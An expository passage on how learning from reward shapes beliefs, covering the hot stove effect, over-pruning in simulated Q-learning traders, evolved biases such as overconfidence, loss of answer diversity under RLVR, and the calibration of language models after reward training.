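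That is true only if the robot can look and choose in the same step. If looking takes a separate step and earns no reward, a myopic agent has no reason to look, because the benefit arrives one step later.

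## Does learning from reward correct its own mistaken beliefs?

Learning from reward corrects a mistaken belief only if the learner keeps acting in ways that test it. A robot that overrates a shortcut will take it and discover its mistake, but one that underrates the shortcut will stay on the longer route and see nothing that contradicts its belief. A short horizon makes this worse because it removes the reason to try the shortcut and check.

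### What information is worth

Suppose a learner must choose each round between a safe option that always gives a reward of 0.5 and an unknown one. With probability 0.3 the unknown option always gives 1, and otherwise it always gives 0, so one try shows which it is. That try earns 0.3 on average, 0.2 less than the safe option, but it gives the learner a 30% chance of earning an extra 0.5 in every later round, an average gain of 0.15 per round.

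A learner that tries the unknown option first and then keeps whichever is better earns 0.3H + 0.7 × 0.5 × (H − 1), or 0.65H − 0.35, over H rounds, while one that never tries it earns 0.5H.

| Rounds that count | Try it first | Never try it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 6.15 | 5.00 |

Information can improve only later decisions, so it has no value to a learner judged on one round. In this example, trying the unknown option is worthwhile if there are at least three rounds. If that option had only a 5% chance of being good, trying it would lower expected reward by 0.45 in that round and raise it by 0.025 in each later round, so it would be worthwhile only with at least twenty rounds.

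The learner that never tries may be perfectly calibrated, since 30% is the correct probability. But it follows a low-information strategy, and in 30% of cases it misses half the available reward for as long as it runs.

Even with a long horizon, the learner must credit the first try with the extra reward that the discovery makes possible later. Many algorithms estimate only the reward each option itself gives, so they would value the unknown option at 0.3 however many rounds remained. Designers usually compensate by making the algorithm choose at random some of the time.

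### The hot stove effect

Learning and competitive selection both repeat what has succeeded, so they are biased against options that at first look worse than they are. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) named this the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on one, hot or cold.

Suppose a learner can choose between a risky option that pays 1.4 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 0.7, and a safe one that pays 0.5. The learner starts with the correct estimate of 0.7 for the risky option. After each try of that option, it moves the estimate halfway to the latest payoff, and it keeps choosing the risky option as long as the estimate is above 0.5. The table shows two such learners.

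| Try | Unlucky learner's payoff | Estimate | Lucky learner's payoff | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 0.70 | – | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.35 | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 2 | Stops trying | 0.35 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 3 | – | 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.96 |
| 4 | – | 0.35 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 5 | – | 0.35 | Stops trying | 0.48 |

The lucky learner keeps trying the option, so its overestimate lasts only until its next bad payoff. But once an estimate falls below 0.5, the learner stops trying the option, so the estimate never changes. Two payoffs of zero in a row are always enough to cause this, so every learner of this kind eventually abandons the better option, after six tries or fewer on average, still believing it is worth less than 0.5.

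Denrell and March found that slower or less precise adaptation, and less reliable memory, reduce the bias. If the learner moves its estimate only a tenth of the way to each payoff, a new learner drops the option only after four zeros in a row. The chance of dropping it within four tries falls from 75% to 6%. Occasional random choices also help, because they lead the learner to retry options it has rejected. In the example, one payoff of 1.4 would lift the unlucky learner's estimate from 0.35 to 0.88, and the learner would start choosing the risky option again.

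The drawback of these protections is that they also make a learner keep trying bad options. If the option always gave a reward of 0, the fast learner would abandon it after one try and the slow one after four. A learner that sometimes chooses at random would keep returning to it indefinitely.

### Smaller samples are enough to cause bias

People and algorithms rarely avoid a disappointing option completely. A firm that has had bad experiences with one university's graduates may still hire a few of them. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2020) shows that the bias persists even when a poor first impression reduces later observations without stopping them.

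In his illustration, payoffs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive and only one more otherwise. It then averages all the payoffs it has observed. On average, ten more observations shrink a first average of +1 to 1/6, while one more shrinks a first average of −1 only to −2/3. Positive and negative first averages are equally common, but the negative ones shrink less, so the mean final average across learners is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end up with an average below zero.

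If the learner takes k observations first, then h more after a positive average or l more after a negative one, and payoffs have standard deviation σ, the bias in this example is:

bias = −σ√k (h − l) / (√(2π) (k + l)(k + h))

The bias is proportional to σ, so a learner underestimates a volatile option more than a steady one with the same mean. It disappears when h equals l, because the first impression then has no effect on the sample size. Denrell proves that the bias has the same direction for any payoff distribution if better first impressions always lead to larger samples. The direction is also the same for learners that give extra weight to recent payoffs, like those in the table. If learners instead take larger samples of options that disappoint at first, they overestimate those options.

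Bayesian learners take sample size into account, and Denrell proves that their beliefs are right on average, because a rational learner can't expect new evidence to move its belief in a particular direction. Yet when payoffs and true means are both normally distributed, most Bayesian learners still end up with beliefs below the prior mean. Those with favourable beliefs have gathered more data and hold more extreme views, while those with unfavourable beliefs have little data and stay close to the prior. The average stays right because a few beliefs far above the prior mean offset the many slightly below it.

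With the sample sizes above, if true means vary as much as single payoffs do, about 53% of Bayesian learners would end up with estimates below the prior average, compared with 50% if they all took the same number of observations. Their beliefs are calibrated but lack information, so processing the existing data better wouldn't fix the problem.

Denrell reports good experimental support for the hot stove effect in individuals. Researchers have also used the effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are, and why bad online reviews persist, since customers who avoid a badly reviewed product don't write the reviews that would correct its average.

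### Why one learner avoids risk and a contest rewards it

The hot stove effect makes learners avoid volatile options, whereas picking the top scorer among many candidates favours them. The same options can produce both results. Suppose the earlier example also includes a steady option that pays 0.6 or 0.8 with equal probability, so its average is 0.7, like the volatile option's. The fast learner never drops the steady option, because its estimate of that option never falls below 0.6, but it always drops the volatile one eventually.

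Suppose a developer tries ten steady and ten volatile options once each and keeps the one with the highest score. That option will be volatile unless all ten volatile options score 0, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening.

The developer chooses only once, so a policy can be selected because its value was overestimated, and the error can then go uncorrected. The learner keeps testing whichever action it currently prefers, which tends to correct overestimates but not underestimates, because it avoids the actions it underestimates. Both errors can occur in the same training process, for example if each network learns to avoid volatile actions and the developer then picks the network with the luckiest test score.

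### Simulated traders that undervalue large orders

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, studied competition among several learners with this bias. In their simulated market, informed traders know the true value of an asset that lasts for one period, and their orders move its price. "Noise traders" buy and sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sets the price after seeing the total orders from the informed and noise traders, and learns from past data how orders relate to value.

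In the baseline there are two informed traders, each running Q-learning. Each trader's algorithm keeps a table with an estimated value for each of 15 order sizes in each situation, defined by the last price, the last asset value and the current asset value. After an order, it updates one entry:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The forgetting rate α is 0.01. At first the traders choose orders at random, then increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate until random choices die out. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and stopped only when no trader's strategy had changed for a million periods. This took between 20 million and about 50 billion periods.

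Informed traders could earn more if they all placed smaller orders, because large orders push the price against them. The next table shows the results of the model's formulas, leaving out noise, for a baseline market in which the investors who ignore news trade heavily. The asset is worth 1 more than usual, and each unit ordered raises the price by about 1/500.

| Orders | First trader's profit | Second trader's profit |
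|---|---|---|
| 167 each (competition) | 55.6 | 55.6 |
| 125 each (cartel) | 62.5 | 62.5 |
| 167 and 125 | 69.4 | 52.1 |

If the second trader orders 125, the first would do better by ordering 167. A trader with accurate estimates would therefore break the cartel unless it expected the other to retaliate.

The simulated traders held back at every noise level (the standard deviation of the noise traders' orders), but the cause depended on the level. In the baseline market, at noise levels below about 2.7, the traders mostly learned to retaliate, ordering cautiously after a modest price movement and aggressively after a large one. Above about 20, they held back mostly because of what Dou and colleagues call "over-pruning bias", in which learning wrongly discards aggressive orders. Both patterns appeared at levels in between. In markets where the investors who ignore news had little influence,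 over-pruning appeared even at a noise level of 0.1.

Dou and colleagues describe a mechanism that closely resembles the hot stove effect, though they don't use that name. When noise traders happen to buy at the same time as an informed trader, the price rises and the informed trader can lose heavily. The trader's algorithm then lowers its estimate of that order's value and avoids repeating it. When noise traders sell instead, the order is unusually profitable, so the algorithm repeats it until the estimate comes back down. Larger orders lose more from the same price movement, so the algorithm is more likely to discard them.

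This can easily happen in the baseline market. At a noise level of 100, noise alone gives the profit on an order of 167 a standard deviation of 33, compared with 25 for an order of 125. With a forgetting rate of 0.01, the estimate for the larger order keeps fluctuating by about 2.4, however many times that order is tried. Near an order of 125, moving up to the next available size adds less than 1 to expected profit, so the fluctuations can hide the gain.

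Early exploration does not prevent this, because early results soon lose almost all their influence. The algorithm tried each order about 1.3 million times through random choices alone, but after another 500 tries an old result carries less than 1% of its original weight.

To test whether the traders were retaliating, the researchers forced one of them to trade more aggressively for one period. That trader earned more and the other earned less. At low noise, both traders then ordered aggressively in the next period, which hurt them both. At high noise, the other trader did not react. Varying the weight the algorithm gave future profit from 0.05 to 0.95 also had little effect in the high-noise market. The algorithm's table recorded prices and asset values but not how reliable its profit estimate for each order was, so weighting future profit more heavily gave it no reason to test orders it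 had estimated poorly.

### Profits, prices and the forgetting rate

Dou and colleagues measure profits on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is what a perfect cartel would earn. At a noise level of 0.1, the average score was about 0.75, which corresponds to profits about 10% above the competitive level. At a noise level of 100, each trader earned about 54 per period, compared with about 49 under competition and 55 under a perfect cartel, according to the model's formulas. Most of the traders' profits came from the investors who ignore news. Those investors lost 88 in total, while noise traders lost 20.

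Prices carried less information as a result. Price informativeness here is the variance of the informed traders' orders divided by the variance of the noise traders' orders. In a full cartel, each of two traders orders a quarter less than under competition, so this ratio falls to 56% of its competitive level. The simulated traders cut their orders by somewhat less than a quarter. More collusion also reduced liquidity and increased mispricing, whichever mechanism produced the collusion.

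The next table gives profits on the 0-to-1 scale for traders with different forgetting rates, at a noise level of 100.

| Forgetting rates | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.001 and 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.1 |

Two forgetful traders earn high profits together because neither discovers that larger orders would be profitable. A trader that forgets slowly earns even more against a forgetful one, but if both forget slowly, most of the extra profit disappears. In another experiment, the traders also learned which forgetting rate to use. They could settle on high rates, even though either could have gained by switching alone to a lower one. Reward therefore did not reliably select the more accurate learning rule.

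### How realistic is the learning rule?

Hao Yang, an economist who discussed the paper at a 2025 workshop, doubted that real traders would train for so long. He argued that training in live markets is costly, that market conditions probably vary widely from one episode to the next, and that there may be too few observations to train an algorithm properly. Billions of periods with fixed rules are hard to find in a real market. But less data would not necessarily remove the bias, since a learner with few observations can also abandon a good option after an unlucky start.

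Yang also pointed to other simulations in which Q-learners preferred safe choices. In his own model of currency crises, for instance, speculators using Q-learning attacked a currency less often. These simulations make the result less likely to be a quirk of one simulated market, but they don't show that it holds for other learning rules.

The fixed forgetting rate matters more. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that the rate must shrink towards zero for the estimates to settle, and when they used a very low rate, most of the collusive profit from over-pruning disappeared. They defend a fixed rate by saying that practitioners often use one. They chose Q-learning partly because it is simple and transparent, and note that real trading systems may use other methods.

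The columnist Aaron Brown made a different objection in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), arguing that collusion means a secret agreement, which Dou and colleagues themselves say is absent. They also concede that over-pruning may not count as collusion under a stricter definition used in earlier research. This dispute is about what to call the outcome, and the choice of term doesn't change the learning bias.

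### Learning to explore

Designers can add random choices to an algorithm, or they can train a policy to explore when exploration is useful, as in meta-reinforcement learning. A network attempts the same task for several episodes, retaining information from earlier ones, before moving on to a new task. Training adjusts its weights across many tasks, so it can learn a general strategy for exploring unfamiliar ones.

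Whether the network learns to explore depends on how training assigns reward. Suppose each task contains a new version of the unknown option from the start of this section, and each episode is one round. If training credits the first choice with only the first episode's reward, the unknown option earns 0.3 and the safe option earns 0.5, so training discourages exploration even if the network has a perfect memory and the task lasts ten episodes. If training credits the first choice with the total reward over all ten episodes, exploring earns 6.15 and always choosing the safe option earns 5.00.

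Exploring increases total reward only if the network uses what it finds, which an untrained network has not yet learned to do. If it switches to a good option only a fraction q of the time after discovering one, exploring still reduces reward by 0.2 but adds only 0.15q per later episode. With three episodes, q must be above 67% for exploring to increase total reward. With ten, 15% is enough. Training on too few episodes can therefore eliminate exploration before the network has learned to benefit from it, much as the unlucky learner dropped the risky option.

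A network can also learn a habit of exploring that suits only its training tasks. Suppose the unknown option is good 30% of the time in training but only 5% of the time in use. A network that still always tries it earns 4.78 on average over ten episodes, less than the 5.00 it would get by playing safe. To avoid this loss, it would need to recognise that the odds had changed.

### Loss of variety in language models

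Developers often train language models on problems whose answers can be checked automatically, a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model explores by producing different answers to the same problem. Ordinary RLVR rewards each answer separately, so the model gets no extra reward for an answer that differs from its others.

A hypothetical model has two methods of solving problems. Method A solves 60% of problems and method B solves the other 40%, but the model can't tell which one a problem needs. If it picks a method at random on each attempt, it solves 50% of problems in one attempt and 99.9% in ten. Training on single answers favours always using method A, which raises the success rate on one attempt to 60%. But the success rate on ten attempts falls to 60%, because the model repeats the same mistake on the other 40% of problems.

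Barzdukas and colleagues' experiment with "Alice" and "Bob" is direct evidence that this kind of training can eliminate a useful behaviour, so that extra attempts no longer produce the answers it gave. In their experiment the lost behaviour earned no reward in training, but the ordinary gradient can also eliminate a method that earns as much reward as its rival.

Rewarding attempts as a group changes the best policy. If the model in the example makes two attempts and earns reward when at least one is correct, it does best by using method A 60% of the time and method B 40%. It then solves 76% of problems, compared with 60% if it always uses method A. The training algorithm would need to credit each answer for its effect on the joint result, as Gao and colleagues' corrected method does.

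## Can a biased learner earn more than an accurate one?

A biased learner can earn more than an accurate one if the bias makes up for another of the learner's limits or changes what rivals do. The learners in the last section underrated good options because they had stopped testing them, so more testing would have raised their reward. Here the bias itself raises expected reward, so measuring reward more accurately would make selection favour the bias more reliably.

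An accurate learner with no limits could copy everything a biased one does, so it would never have to earn less. Each result below therefore depends on some limit on the accurate learner, such as a fixed rule for turning beliefs into actions, noisy choices, too little time to learn, or no way to anticipate how rivals will react.

### Unequal costs of error

Suppose a hiker sees something long and dark on the path that could be a snake or a stick. Walking around it lowers the hiker's reward by 1, and stepping on a snake lowers it by 50. The detour is worthwhile if 50 times the chance of a snake is more than 1, so the hiker should make it whenever that chance is above 2%, even though the object will often be a stick.

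Error management theory holds that evolution shaped human cognition to avoid the errors that were most harmful to our ancestors, even if this made less harmful errors more frequent. The bias could be in people's beliefs or in their threshold for acting on them. The table compares three hikers who see an object with a 10% chance of being a snake.

| Hiker | Believed chance of a snake | Makes a detour above | Expected loss if a detour costs 1 | Expected loss if a detour costs 10 |
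|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate belief, fixed threshold | 10% | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| Inflated belief, fixed threshold | 80% | 50% | 1 | 10 |
| Accurate belief, adjustable threshold | 10% | 2%, or 20% if a detour costs 10 | 1 | 5 |

If the penalty for a detour is always 1, selection between the first two hikers favours the false belief. But the third hiker matches the better of them at either penalty. When the penalty is 1, selection favours the behaviour that a low threshold produces, and a false belief is only one way to produce it.

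Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, make the same distinction with a gamble that pays $10,000 with probability 1% and otherwise loses $1. Accepting it is a mistake in hindsight 99% of the time, but it gains about $99 on average, and a person can accept it without holding any false beliefs. In their model, even a small difference between the costs of the two errors strongly affects choices, whether or not beliefs are biased. A bias in how people interpret evidence has a more limited effect, and unless it is strong, people who learn by Bayes' rule still tend to move towards the truth.

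As the model predicted, people in their experiment made more of the errors with small penalties and fewer of those with large penalties. A prompt meant to activate a supposed bias towards seeing intentional agents everywhere had no detectable effect on choices. One failed prompt is weak evidence against the bias, but the experiment shows that people can respond to unequal penalties without it.

Varying the loss from a detour would remove the advantage of the inflated belief. If that loss is 1 on half of all walks and 10 on the other half, the three hikers lose 5, 5.5 and 3 on average. Watching the hikers for longer would not remove the advantage, because the losses in the table are already averages. The number of rivals also makes no difference, because they don't affect a hiker's losses.

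### Overconfidence about winning

Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, modelled two individuals who can each claim a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that individual gets it without a fight. If both do, each pays a cost c and the more capable one wins. The expected payoff is:

chance of winning a fight × (r − c) − chance of losing a fight × c + chance of taking it unopposed × r

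Each individual misjudges its rival's capability by a random amount and claims the resource if it believes it is stronger. An overconfident individual also overestimates its own capability by a fixed amount.

To see why this can be beneficial, consider an unbiased individual that perceives an exact tie. Suppose the errors are normally distributed and vary as much as the real differences in capability. If the individual claims the resource, its rival will stay away 50% of the time, and the individual will win a fight 15% of the time and lose one 35% of the time. Claiming therefore earns 0.65r − 0.5c on average, which is positive if r is more than about 0.77 times c.

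If the resource is worth twice the cost of a fight, c, claiming it at a perceived tie earns 0.8c. Claiming at a slight perceived disadvantage would also yield a gain, but the unbiased individual's rule is to stay away. The overconfident individual makes these claims because it mistakes a slight disadvantage for an advantage.

When Johnson and Fowler simulated normally distributed errors, overconfidence evolved if r/c was above about 0.7, and underconfidence evolved below that. Accurate self-assessment was stable only at the exact balance point between the two. In a simpler version, where everyone's error is the same size but random in direction, the whole population evolves overconfidence equal to that error if r/c is above 1.5. If r/c is between 1/3 and 1.5, overconfident and underconfident individuals can coexist, and a population of unbiased individuals is also stable if errors are small.

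McNamara, Houston and Leimar (2021), in *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, call this result an artefact of the decision rule, following an earlier criticism by Marshall, Trimmer and Houston. Individuals in the model can't use r and c when they decide, so evolution can only adjust their behaviour by distorting their estimate of who would win. An accurate individual that claimed the resource even when at a slight disadvantage would do just as well. Johnson and Fowler defend the rule as a quick, low-effort shortcut that evolution could easily have found. Although that may be true of animals, the model is better evidence that selection favours bold claims than that it favours false beliefs.

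The advantage is in average payoff, so more contests between the same types would not remove it. Varying the stakes could, because a fixed level of overconfidence suits only some ratios of r to c. Adding a third contestant left the threshold at 0.7. Better information about rivals would reduce the bias, because the best level of overconfidence falls as the error in judging rivals falls. With no error, the weaker individual would always give way and nobody would fight.

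### Rivals who are also learning

A bias can also raise a learner's payoff by changing what rivals learn. McNamara, Dall and colleagues (2024) give an example in *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition*, in which five players repeatedly choose between actions A and B. A player's payoff in each round is the number of players who chose the opposite action. If everyone chooses at random, each player earns 2 on average.

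Suppose one player always chooses B while the other four learn from their payoffs. B is now more crowded, so the learners move towards A until both actions give them the same payoff, which happens when each learner chooses B a third of the time. The stubborn player then earns 4 × 2/3 = 2.67, while the learners still earn 2. The same calculation gives the following payoffs for other group sizes.

| Players | Average payoff if all choose at random | Stubborn player's payoff among learners | Gain |
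|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 5 | 2 | 2.67 | 33% |
| 10 | 4.5 | 5.06 | 12.5% |
| 50 | 24.5 | 25.01 | 2% |

This advantage therefore requires at least one rival to influence, and it shrinks as the number of rivals grows, because each player then has less effect on the others.

In the 2021 study, McNamara and colleagues let a bias of this kind evolve in the hawk-dove game, where two animals compete for food. A hawk fights for the food, and a dove gives way to a hawk. Getting the food gave a reward of 2, and losing a fight gave a reward of −4. Each animal kept an estimate of the reward from each action and usually chose the action with the higher estimate.

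An animal that overvalued food relative to injury played hawk more often. Others in its group then did worse as hawks and learned to play dove, which benefited the biased animal. In simulated evolution, the bias became substantial in small groups but almost disappeared in groups of 50. Average payoffs fell once the bias had spread, whereas the simulated traders in the previous section profited from a shared bias.

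*Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* (Leimar and McNamara, 2019) models group members that learn how much to invest in a joint project. If one invests less, the others gradually invest more to compensate. But each individual learns only from immediate reward, so it never discovers that the others are responding to its own lower investment. Evolution makes up for this by producing individuals that overestimate the cost of investing and so invest less. The bias was strongest in pairs, and learners that invested alone evolved no bias on average.

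Extending the horizon by judging learners over more rounds would do little to reduce the biased learner's advantage. In a symmetric version of their game, McNamara, Dall and colleagues found that selection away from unbiased learning was about equally strong regardless of how many rounds the group played. Extending the horizon by crediting each action with the rewards that follow from rivals' responses could remove the advantage, because an accurate learner could then discover those responses. Mixing in tasks without rivals should also weaken the bias, since overvaluing an action there only reduces reward.

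Accurate learners do not necessarily disappear. The 2024 study simulated a game in which animals either search for food or take it from others that find it. One simulated population split into three types. The first overvalued food it found, the second overvalued food it took from others, and the third had little bias and adapted to whichever group it joined.

Missing information can also help a learner. Dridi and Lehmann (2015), in *A model for the evolution of reinforcement learning in fluctuating games*, compared learners that knew only the payoffs of actions they had taken with learners that could also work out what the other action would have paid. The less informed learners could win when they kept the same cooperative partner, even though the extra information carried no penalty. When individuals met new partners at random each time, selection tended to favour the better-informed learners.

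### How strongly should a learner respond to payoffs?

Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, studied noise instead of bias. Their players repeatedly compare their current payoff with what the other action would have earned against the same move by their partner. They then switch with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−β × gain from switching))

The number β is the player's sensitivity to payoffs. When β is zero, the player decides at random, with equal odds, whether to switch, and when β is very large, it switches only if switching would raise its payoff. Sensitivity itself evolves according to the average payoff it brings over many rounds.

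In a donation game, each player can help the other by giving up some of its own payoff. More sensitive learners help less often and earn more than their partners, so sensitivity keeps rising. Average payoffs fall as everyone stops helping. Couto and colleagues found the same rise in most prisoner's dilemmas, the wider class of games that includes the donation game.

The result changes in snowdrift games, which a University of Amsterdam summary compares to sharing an office kitchen. Everyone wants it clean but would rather someone else did the work. In the paper's example, a player who cleans alone gets 0.1 while the other gets 1.5. If both clean, each gets 1, and if neither does, each gets 0.

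When a player with a sensitivity of 2 is the only one cleaning and reconsiders, it stops 45% of the time, although stopping costs it 0.1. A player with a sensitivity of 16 stops only 17% of the time. Once the noisy player stops, its sensitive partner will probably start cleaning. The paper's formulas give these average payoffs:

| Learner | Partner's sensitivity is 2 | Partner's sensitivity is 16 |
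|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 2 | 0.618 | 0.735 |
| Sensitivity 16 | 0.628 | 0.727 |

A noisy learner earns 17% more than its sensitive partner, but only about 1% more than it would if it were sensitive too, so selection for noise is weak in this example. When sensitivity can take any value, it rises from zero and settles at 5.58. Sensitivity settled at a finite level in most snowdrift games.

In coordination games, players do best by matching each other's choices. In some of these games, where mutual cooperation was the best outcome but defecting was safer, the population split into one group that chose almost at random and another that responded closely to payoffs. The first group sometimes drew its partners into cooperating, which benefited both.

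The payoffs are already long-run averages, so judging players for longer would not remove the advantage of noise. Adding a third player did not remove it either. Couto and colleagues also tried four other learning rules, which could give quite different results for the same game, although each favoured limited sensitivity in some games. A policy that faced several kinds of game would do best to adjust its sensitivity to each, since donation games and snowdrift games favour different levels.

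### Good news and noisy choices

Noise in a learner's choices can make a biased estimate useful. In *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*, Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz simulated learners that repeatedly chose between options with uncertain payoffs. Some had a confirmation bias, meaning they learned more from good news than bad about the option they had chosen, and more from bad news than good about the option they had rejected. The biased learners earned more than the unbiased ones.

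Suppose one option pays 1 with probability 0.6 and another pays 1 with probability 0.4, and the learner sees both results every round. It chooses the better option with probability:

1 / (1 + exp(−5 × estimated gap between the options))

An unbiased learner eventually learns that the gap is 0.2, so it chooses the better option 73% of the time. A biased learner might give news that confirms its choice three times the weight of news that doesn't. If it learns in small steps, its estimates settle near 0.8 and 0.2. Both are wrong, but they put the gap at 0.6, so the learner chooses the better option 95% of the time. It earns 0.59 per round, compared with 0.55 for the unbiased learner.

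The bias compensates for a choice rule that responds too weakly to differences between the options. If the 5 in the formula became 15, an unbiased learner would also choose correctly 95% of the time. At 50, the unbiased learner would almost never make a mistake. The biased learner could still get stuck on the worse option after an unlucky start, because it would keep discounting evidence against its choice. Lefebvre and colleagues likewise conclude that the bias can maximise reward if decisions have limited computational precision.

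Other simulations suggest that a related bias, giving more weight to good outcomes than bad ones for the chosen option, helps in a range of environments. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Understanding Learning and Choice Under Uncertainty* tested this positivity bias in tasks where the better and worse options sometimes swapped places. Larger biases correlated with better choices, at 0.90 when the options gave rewards 40% and 10% of the time and 0.70 when they gave them 80% and 20% of the time. *Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2025) simulated the evolution of such learners and found that positivity bias was stable in many environments. A tendency simply to repeat past choices evolved less consistently.

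The human evidence is less clear, because a person who repeats choices out of habit can look like one who discounts bad news. *Dissociation between asymmetric value updating and perseverance in human reinforcement learning* reanalysed choices by 20 people and found a positivity bias when its statistical model left out habit, but could no longer detect the bias when the model allowed for gradually formed habits. This casts doubt on how common the bias is in people, but not on the simulations of how much a biased learner can earn.

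More rounds would not remove the biased learner's advantage as long as choices stayed equally noisy. The number of rivals doesn't matter in these tasks. A new kind of decision can make the bias harmful, though, because the bias also makes the learner expect too much reward. If the learner in the example could take a guaranteed 0.7 instead of playing, an accurate learner would judge both options to be worth less than that. The biased learner thinks the better option is worth 0.8, so it would tend to keep playing and earn less.

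### Generalising too widely

A learner with little time can gain by treating different situations as alike. O'Connor (2017), in *Evolving to Generalize*, studied a task in which each situation has its own best action, and the best action for a similar situation earns nearly as much. An ordinary learner strengthens a successful action only in the situation where it worked, while a generalising learner also strengthens it in similar situations.

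Generalising eventually limits how well a learner can do. O'Connor's simplest example has two situations, in each of which the right action earns a reward of 2 and the wrong one earns 1. A learner that also applies 10% of each reward to the other situation ends up choosing the right action only five times in six, while the success rate of a learner that doesn't generalise approaches 100%.

Early on, however, a learner that generalises can earn more. With 100 equally common situations and 1,000 rounds, each situation comes up only about ten times, too few for a learner to test 100 actions in each. O'Connor modelled a population that had to learn a new task of this size every 1,000 rounds. Selection favoured a learner that spread each lesson across a moderate range of situations (a standard deviation of 10) over both the ordinary learner and learners that generalised more or less widely.

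Unlike the advantages described so far, this one shrinks with a longer horizon. The ordinary learner did best in the longest trials, which lasted up to a million rounds. But more variety within the task helped the generalising learner, because it left less time to learn about each situation separately. Rivals had no effect on payoffs.

Generalising gave no advantage when only a nearly exact action earned much reward. A learner that generalises loses little reward, even in the long run, when many situations share the same best action. A bird may see berries in thousands of combinations of colour, size and smell, but it only has to decide whether to eat them. Generalising then causes lasting mistakes only near the boundary between edible and inedible berries.

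### Does selection favour accurate perception?

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues that evolution shaped perception to guide useful behaviour, not to show the world as it is. In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021), Prakash, Hoffman and colleagues support this with a theorem about two strategies that receive the same sensory signals. The "truth" strategy works out which state of the world is most probable and acts on that state's payoff. The "fitness" strategy chooses the signal with the highest expected payoff.

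Suppose an animal must choose between a red fruit and a blue one. The red fruit has a 60% chance of being ripe, which gives a payoff of 5. Otherwise it is rotten and gives nothing. The blue fruit always gives 4. An animal using the truth strategy concludes that the red fruit is ripe and picks it, earning 3 on average. An animal using the fitness strategy picks the blue fruit and earns 4.

The theorem considers all possible payoff functions and prior probabilities for the states of the world. If there are n possible perceptions, the probability that the fitness strategy does strictly better than the truth strategy is at least:

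(n − 3) / (n − 1)

This is 50% for five perceptions, 90% for 21 and 99% for 201. The result doesn't require a penalty for computation, but it depends on how the theorem defines truth. The truth strategy considers only the most probable state. An animal that remembered the 40% chance of rotten fruit and weighed both payoffs would also choose blue. The theorem therefore shows that acting on a single best guess can lower payoffs, not that having accurate probabilities does.

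It also assumes that perception serves one fixed payoff function and that payoffs need not have any particular relation to the structure of the world. Berke and colleagues challenged the first assumption in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022). A person may want a stick as firewood one day and as a weapon the next, but the stick looks the same on both days. One perceptual system has to serve both goals. In their evolutionary simulations, the difference between perception tuned to payoffs and accurate perception disappeared as the number of independent goals increased.

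Suppose each goal makes every state of the world either good or bad, with equal probability. Two states then have the same value for one goal 50% of the time, so a system pursuing only that goal can often treat them as the same without losing reward. They match on all of five goals only 3% of the time, and on all of ten goals 0.1% of the time. A system that serves all ten goals equally well must therefore distinguish almost every pair of states. Similarly, a wider range of tasks made an agent's world model easier to recover.

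A longer horizon would not have this effect if the goal stayed the same. Neither model depends on the number of rivals. Berke and colleagues' argument also requires perception to stay fixed when goals change. A system that could relearn what to perceive for each new goal could merge a different set of states for each one and still earn as much reward as an accurate system.

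## What does reward training do to the calibration of language models?

Unlike the learners in the last section, which revealed their beliefs only through their choices, a language model can also state its confidence. Training pushes that stated confidence to match the model's accuracy only if the reward depends on it. A reward that checks only the answer tends to raise the model's confidence. Calibration can still improve on tasks where accuracy rises faster than confidence, but it gets worse where accuracy stays the same. Rewards that also score the stated confidence can remove most of the calibration error on tasks like those used in training, and less of it on other tasks.

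### Confidence in words and in probabilities

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. The answers expressed no doubt, but their variety suggests that the model didn't give any one date a high probability.

Studies of calibration need to specify which kind of confidence they measure. Sequence probability is the probability the model assigns to its whole answer, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of the successive words. Stated confidence is the number the model writes when asked how sure it is. When a model is allowed to decline to answer, answering also indicates some confidence.

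Before reward training, developers pretrain a language model to predict the next word of existing text. Pretraining uses the logarithmic score, a proper scoring rule, so it pushes the model's probabilities towards calibration. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that pretrained models are calibrated in related senses.

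A calibrated model can still make false statements. A model with no information about someone's birthday could give each date a probability of 1/365, which is calibrated, but any date it produced would be wrong 364 times out of 365. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model's error rate on such facts is at least roughly the fraction that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, we would expect at least about 20% of the birthdays the model gives to be wrong. Later training that teaches the model to say "I don't know" makes it more reliable, even though its probabilities no longer match the original text.

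OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers were less calibrated after post-training, the stage that includes reward training, than before it. Damani and colleagues cite the report as evidence that standard reward training often worsens calibration.

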